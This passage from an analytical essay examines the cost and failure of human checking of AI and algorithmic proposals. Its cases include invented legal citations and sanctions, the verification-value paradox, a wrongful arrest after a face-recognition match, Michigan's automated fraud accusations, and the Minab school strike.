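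Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine tasks on which beginners used to practise. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experienced workers also produce the records that developers use to train AI to replace them. The capacity to check would therefore fall while the amount of work waiting to be checked rises.

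The incentive to skip checks is real, and early AI products spread fastest where users can judge the output in seconds, which fits the model. But the size of the predicted drift is uncertain. A drop in jobs for beginners now doesn't prove that there will be too few competent checkers in ten years, and Catalini and colleagues themselves suggest that practice on AI simulations could replace some of the lost training. Firms can also limit what they automate. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports the Catalini team's advice to expand automation only as fast as people can trust it, though a firm may find this advice expensive to follow if its rivals ignore it.

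### The reply that AI also makes checking cheaper

Checking a paper need not always depend on human time. Cunningham argues that language models may be relatively better at refereeing papers than at writing them. He predicts that people will publish documents with a checklist, filled in by several AI models, showing whether the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. If that works, being unknown will matter less for an author with a good paper. Similarly, STOC 2026 offered authors an optional AI review of their mathematics before submission. The committee then doesn't have to find the errors that authors fix at that stage.

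Whether this shortens the queue depends on how many proposals AI adds. If AI halves the time per check, the team in the first example can handle 20 proposals a week, and the average delay at 9.5 arrivals a week drops from two weeks to less than a day. If arrivals also double, the delay is one week. If they triple, as ICLR's submissions did in a year, the backlog grows without limit.

Ma doubts that better AI checkers will be enough, partly because careless or dishonest people can keep submitting work from unreliable systems, however good the best systems become. That is true, but a good automatic check would reject most of that work with little effort. Ma also argues that a check has to be applied to every paper and is harder to run in parallel than generation. This is convincing only when a person has to take part in the check. Given enough machines, running a thousand Lean checks at once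 is as easy as generating a thousand proofs.

Automatic checks are not yet good enough for most papers. Ma cites tests in which AI systems found far too few of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts to serve as a filter, and AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would draw it once, and every later reader could check a single link without reconstructing the whole argument. But an AI system can produce a plausible diagram as easily as a plausible paper, so someone still has to confirm that the evidence supports the claims.

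Reviewers also judge whether a finding is new and important. ICLR's organisers describe this judgement as entirely subjective, and the AI models in the *TASTE* experiment were barely better than chance at a similar one. So even if AI referees took over much of the search for errors, a committee could still have 1,665 papers to rank by novelty and importance.

In laboratory science, checking an AI's output often means running an experiment, which faster reading does not speed up. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI research systems, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

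## Court and investigation records of missing or skipped checks

When a laboratory has too many hypotheses to test, leaving some untested may delay a discovery but rarely harms anyone directly. Court files and official inquiries describe what happened when people acted on proposals that nobody had properly tested. In some cases, no check existed that could have caught the error. In others, the user skipped a quick check, or the check came only after an action that nobody could fully undo. Better tests help in the first kind of case, but not when a lawyer skips a two-minute check that already exists.

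### Invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. When an AI system drafts the argument, it also generates the citations, and some may refer to decisions that don't exist. Anyone with a good legal database can usually look up a citation in a minute or two.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such cases, records that the passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about them, the lawyers supplied copies that ChatGPT had also written, so they had in effect used ChatGPT to check its own output. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the citations instead of correcting them.

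The case also briefly made the check less reliable. The judge attached one invented decision to his opinion as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, at first imported the invented decision's full text, with links. The companies removed the text within a few days.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since recorded far more cases. The earliest count below comes from Willison (2025), and the latest comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

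| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 3.8 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are from the United States. Vaquill attributes 885 of those to people without a lawyer and 587 to lawyers. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of the growth in the total may come from older decisions that Charlotin found later, but the yearly figures are based on decision dates. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

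Better models still produce false citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The share that were invented or carried the wrong case name fell from about 25% for the early versions to 1.23% for one from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would contain at least one such error 22% of the time at the 1.23% rate and 74% at the 6.57% rate. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to check.

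Looking up a citation also doesn't show whether the decision supports the argument. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A database of decisions can't reveal that error, so somebody has to compare the filing with the trial record.

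### Why people skip a two-minute check

Some people who file invented citations don't know they need to check them. Liu and colleagues note that people without a lawyer are often unaware that AI invents cases, and that many can't use the commercial databases. CourtListener, the free US alternative, is incomplete and returned no result for 132 genuine citations in the researchers' test material. Canada has a free national database, so a Canadian tribunal could reasonably describe the check as a simple search.

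Lawyers have fewer excuses, though some have told courts they lacked time. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that sanctions keep lawyers checking because skipping a check now costs them more than doing it. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs 50 minutes to look up 25 citations, which is $250 of work. In US cases where lawyers had to pay money, the median sum is $3,000. A lawyer who thought only about money would skip the check if the chance of having to pay that sum were below about 8%.

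Cao could still be right despite the rising counts, since most lawyers may check while a careless minority produces hundreds of cases. But the counts show that the penalties so far haven't been enough to stop that minority. Most of the cases also involve people who have no licence to lose.

Courts have become stricter. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on November 24 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and other misconduct. So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights that month banned a lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, Mullane (2026) explains that the US immigration appeals board suspended a lawyer for six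 months because another court had already suspended him for a brief with invented material and for false statements about his use of AI.

The opposing side often does the check instead, at much greater expense. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a penalty and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the false citations. These orders make the person who skipped the check pay for it, which curl's maintainers have no practical way to do. But the orders can't restore the time that judges lose or help a client whose case ends because of a lawyer's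 mistake.

Automatic checkers can help, but they aren't yet good enough to replace a person. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and combined them with incorrect AI summaries of real cases. An agent based on GPT-5 missed 16% of the errors, and 59% of its warnings were false alarms. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 missed 37% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were false. The GPT-5 agent is therefore better for a lawyer who will look into every warning, and the Claude agent for a court clerk with little time. Half of the excerpts contained an error, far more than in ordinary filings, so a larger share of warnings would probably be false in practice.

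Nearly all the agents found more than 80% of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name. Even the GPT-5 agent found only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. A checker can also make the mistake of treating a failed search as proof that a citation was invented. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, while GPT-5, which also searched other sources, flagged 25%.

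### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any efficiency gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. Net value here means the time and money AI saves, minus the time and money spent checking its work for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

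The argument is that lawyers must verify everything AI produces for them, because they have a strict duty not to mislead a court. AI systems reproduce patterns in text without any built-in connection to the facts, and users can't see how they reached an answer. Lawyers must check more thoroughly as they entrust more important work to AI, because an error then costs the client more. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in a newspaper article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and doesn't claim to have measured the two costs.

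Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an example that supports Yuvaraj's argument. An AI system does legal research that would take a lawyer 10 hours and returns 25 citations. The lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the stated point. This could take eight hours or more (about 19 minutes per citation), so the AI would save two hours at most.

But much of that work isn't extra, because a lawyer who did the research by hand would also have to read the 25 cases, and the 10 hours presumably include that reading. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, similarly argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a mediocre draft is often quicker than starting from nothing. It also objects that Yuvaraj ignores how often lawyers make mistakes or cite cases they haven't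 read, and that he relies on studies of older tools.

A reader objected that an invented case takes longer to check than a real one, because nobody can find a case that doesn't exist. Lawyers using traditional research methods rarely have to search for such a case. The objection is a good one, but it applies mainly to opponents and judges, who can't simply discard a citation they can't find because they have to establish whether the lawyer who filed it misled the court. The lawyer who asked for the draft can discard any citation that doesn't turn up in the first search, which saves time but loses a few good citations.

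Experimental evidence also counts against the paradox. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned law students to use one of two AI tools or none. The tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. If a 50% gain means 50% more work per hour, a three-hour task takes two hours, and an additional check would have to take an hour to cancel the saving. However, the students had no client or judge to answer to, so they may have checked less than a practising lawyer should.

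The paradox seems too strong as a general claim, because checking time need not rise by as much as drafting time falls. Suppose a lawyer needs 10 hours to write a document, or one hour to produce it with AI and four to check it. AI then saves five hours. If a faster model produces the document in 10 minutes and the check still takes four hours, the saving rises to almost six hours. Yuvaraj is right that checking limits the gain from a faster generator, since the saving in this example can never exceed six hours.

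Checking less would raise that limit, but a lawyer needs grounds for doing so. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 permits less verification if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer who can't run such tests must either check everything or accept an unknown risk. Test results can also go out of date because companies keep changing their models, sometimes without changing the name.

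### Arrests after a face recognition match

Face recognition software compares a picture with a gallery of known faces and ranks them by similarity. It doesn't generate text, but its ranking serves as a proposal that a particular person may be the one in the picture.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in 2018. According to the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill, the state police had searched about 49 million photographs for a match to a blurry image from the shop's camera. The software returned 243 candidates and ranked Williams's old driving-licence photograph ninth, and the person running the search judged it the best match. The resulting report carried a printed warning that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest.

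A detective then showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor, who chose Williams. The contractor had seen the thief only in the same video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 to settle a lawsuit.

A search of a large gallery produces many wrong matches even if the software is very accurate. Suppose it wrongly matches one stranger in a million and recognises the culprit 90% of the time.

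| Photographs of different people | Wrong matches expected | Share of matches that are right if the culprit is in the gallery | Share if there is an even chance that the culprit is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 1 | 47% | 31% |
| 49 million | 49 | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Even if the culprit were certain to be in the largest gallery, the software could wrongly match only about one stranger in 54 million for half of its matches to be right. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, every match is wrong. If a list of 243 candidates contains 243 different people, at least 242 of them are innocent, however accurate the software is.

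Showing the matched face to a witness is not an independent check, because the software chose that person for resembling the culprit. Suppose half of the matches shown to witnesses are right, and a witness picks out the real culprit 70% of the time. If witnesses picked an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, 93% of the people they identified would be guilty. That 5% rate might be realistic for someone the police suspected for unrelated reasons. If witnesses picked an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, only 58% of the people they identified would be guilty. The software and the witness tend to make the same mistake because both rely on appearance. In Williams's case the check was even less independent, because both had relied on the same video.

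A useful check would use evidence other than the face, such as a fingerprint, a phone's location or an alibi. At the time of the theft, Williams was driving home from work and had posted a video from his car. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that police in the United States had wrongly arrested at least eight people after face recognition matches. The newspaper found that basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of them before their arrest.

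In these cases, the witness's choice added little evidence, and the police skipped easy checks that could have added more. Detroit's settlement addresses both problems. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They also need independent evidence before they hold a line-up.

### Michigan's automated fraud accusations

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, was a rule-based classifier rather than a text generator. From October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it to compare what unemployed people had reported with employers' records and to propose accusations of fraud. A mismatch could have an innocent cause, for example if the software spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the whole quarter, including weeks when they had not worked.

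The agency sent suspects a questionnaire and gave them 10 days to answer. The questionnaire often went to an online account that they had stopped using after their benefits ended. If they didn't reply, the system found them guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would owe $10,000 plus interest. Suspects could appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state began to collect.

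The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in 2017.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together that is about 44,000 false accusations. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 findings. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't prove that human involvement halved the error rate. More than two in five of the findings with human involvement were still wrong, so it was not an adequate check.

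The rule for acting on a proposal justifies automatic penalties at 15% precision only if a false accusation does less than about 18% as much harm as a correct one does good. That is hard to believe when a false accusation could take a quarter of somebody's wages. By August 2017 the agency had said it would refund about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Refunds can't fully compensate people who lost a home or went bankrupt while they waited.

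Michigan's main mistake was to let each accusation take effect before anybody had confirmed it. The same software might have been useful for deciding which claims to investigate. If a caseworker had needed an hour to check each of the 40,195 findings, the agency would have needed about 12 more people over those 22 months. They would have rejected most of the accusations, but each wrong one would have led only to an hour's work and perhaps an awkward phone call.

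### The strike on a school in Minab

In war, a check made after a strike can't undo the harm. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

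The proposal was a target, and people were supposed to check it before the strike. The reason their review failed is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the failure to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so there was no public official account of whether AI contributed to the error.

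Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time, though it isn't primarily a text generator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Even if a human does make the final decision, the check may still be inadequate, because an officer who approves a target after comparing it with the same outdated record will repeat the record's mistake.

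The explanations in the press describe different failures, and more than one could be true. If the intelligence was out of date, the reviewers needed a fresh source, such as a recent satellite image. If somebody ignored a warning, a check had worked but people failed to act on it. If reviewers deferred to the AI, as some radiologists and doctors did in experiments, their approval may have been little more than a formality.

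The pace of the strikes is a reason for concern but not evidence of a skipped check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a proper review takes a team one hour, keeping up would take about 42 teams working around the clock. But planners may have chosen and reviewed many of the targets before the war began, and nobody outside the US government can tell how long they spent reviewing the school as a target.

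### What case records can't show

Charlotin's database contains only errors that somebody noticed and a court then discussed. It omits invented citations that lawyers deleted before filing and those that nobody noticed. The 361 US lawyer cases from 2026 could come from 36,100 AI-assisted filings, a rate of one in 100, or from 3.6 million, a rate of about one in 10,000. The rise in cases could reflect more use of AI, more suspicious judges or more careless lawyers.

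Lists of wrongful arrests involving face recognition can miss innocent people who, without an alibi to help clear their names, plead guilty. The lists also leave out matches that the police investigated and correctly dismissed, so nobody can calculate a false-pass rate from them.

Michigan's figures are much more informative because the agency reviewed its fraud findings whether or not the accused had complained. They show what share of the accusations were correct, but not how much real fraud the system missed. Courts could get similar figures by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including filings that nobody has challenged.

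Such an audit should include filings that people wrote without AI. Liu and colleagues ran their checking agents on briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and found more than 10 citation errors that the original authors had made.
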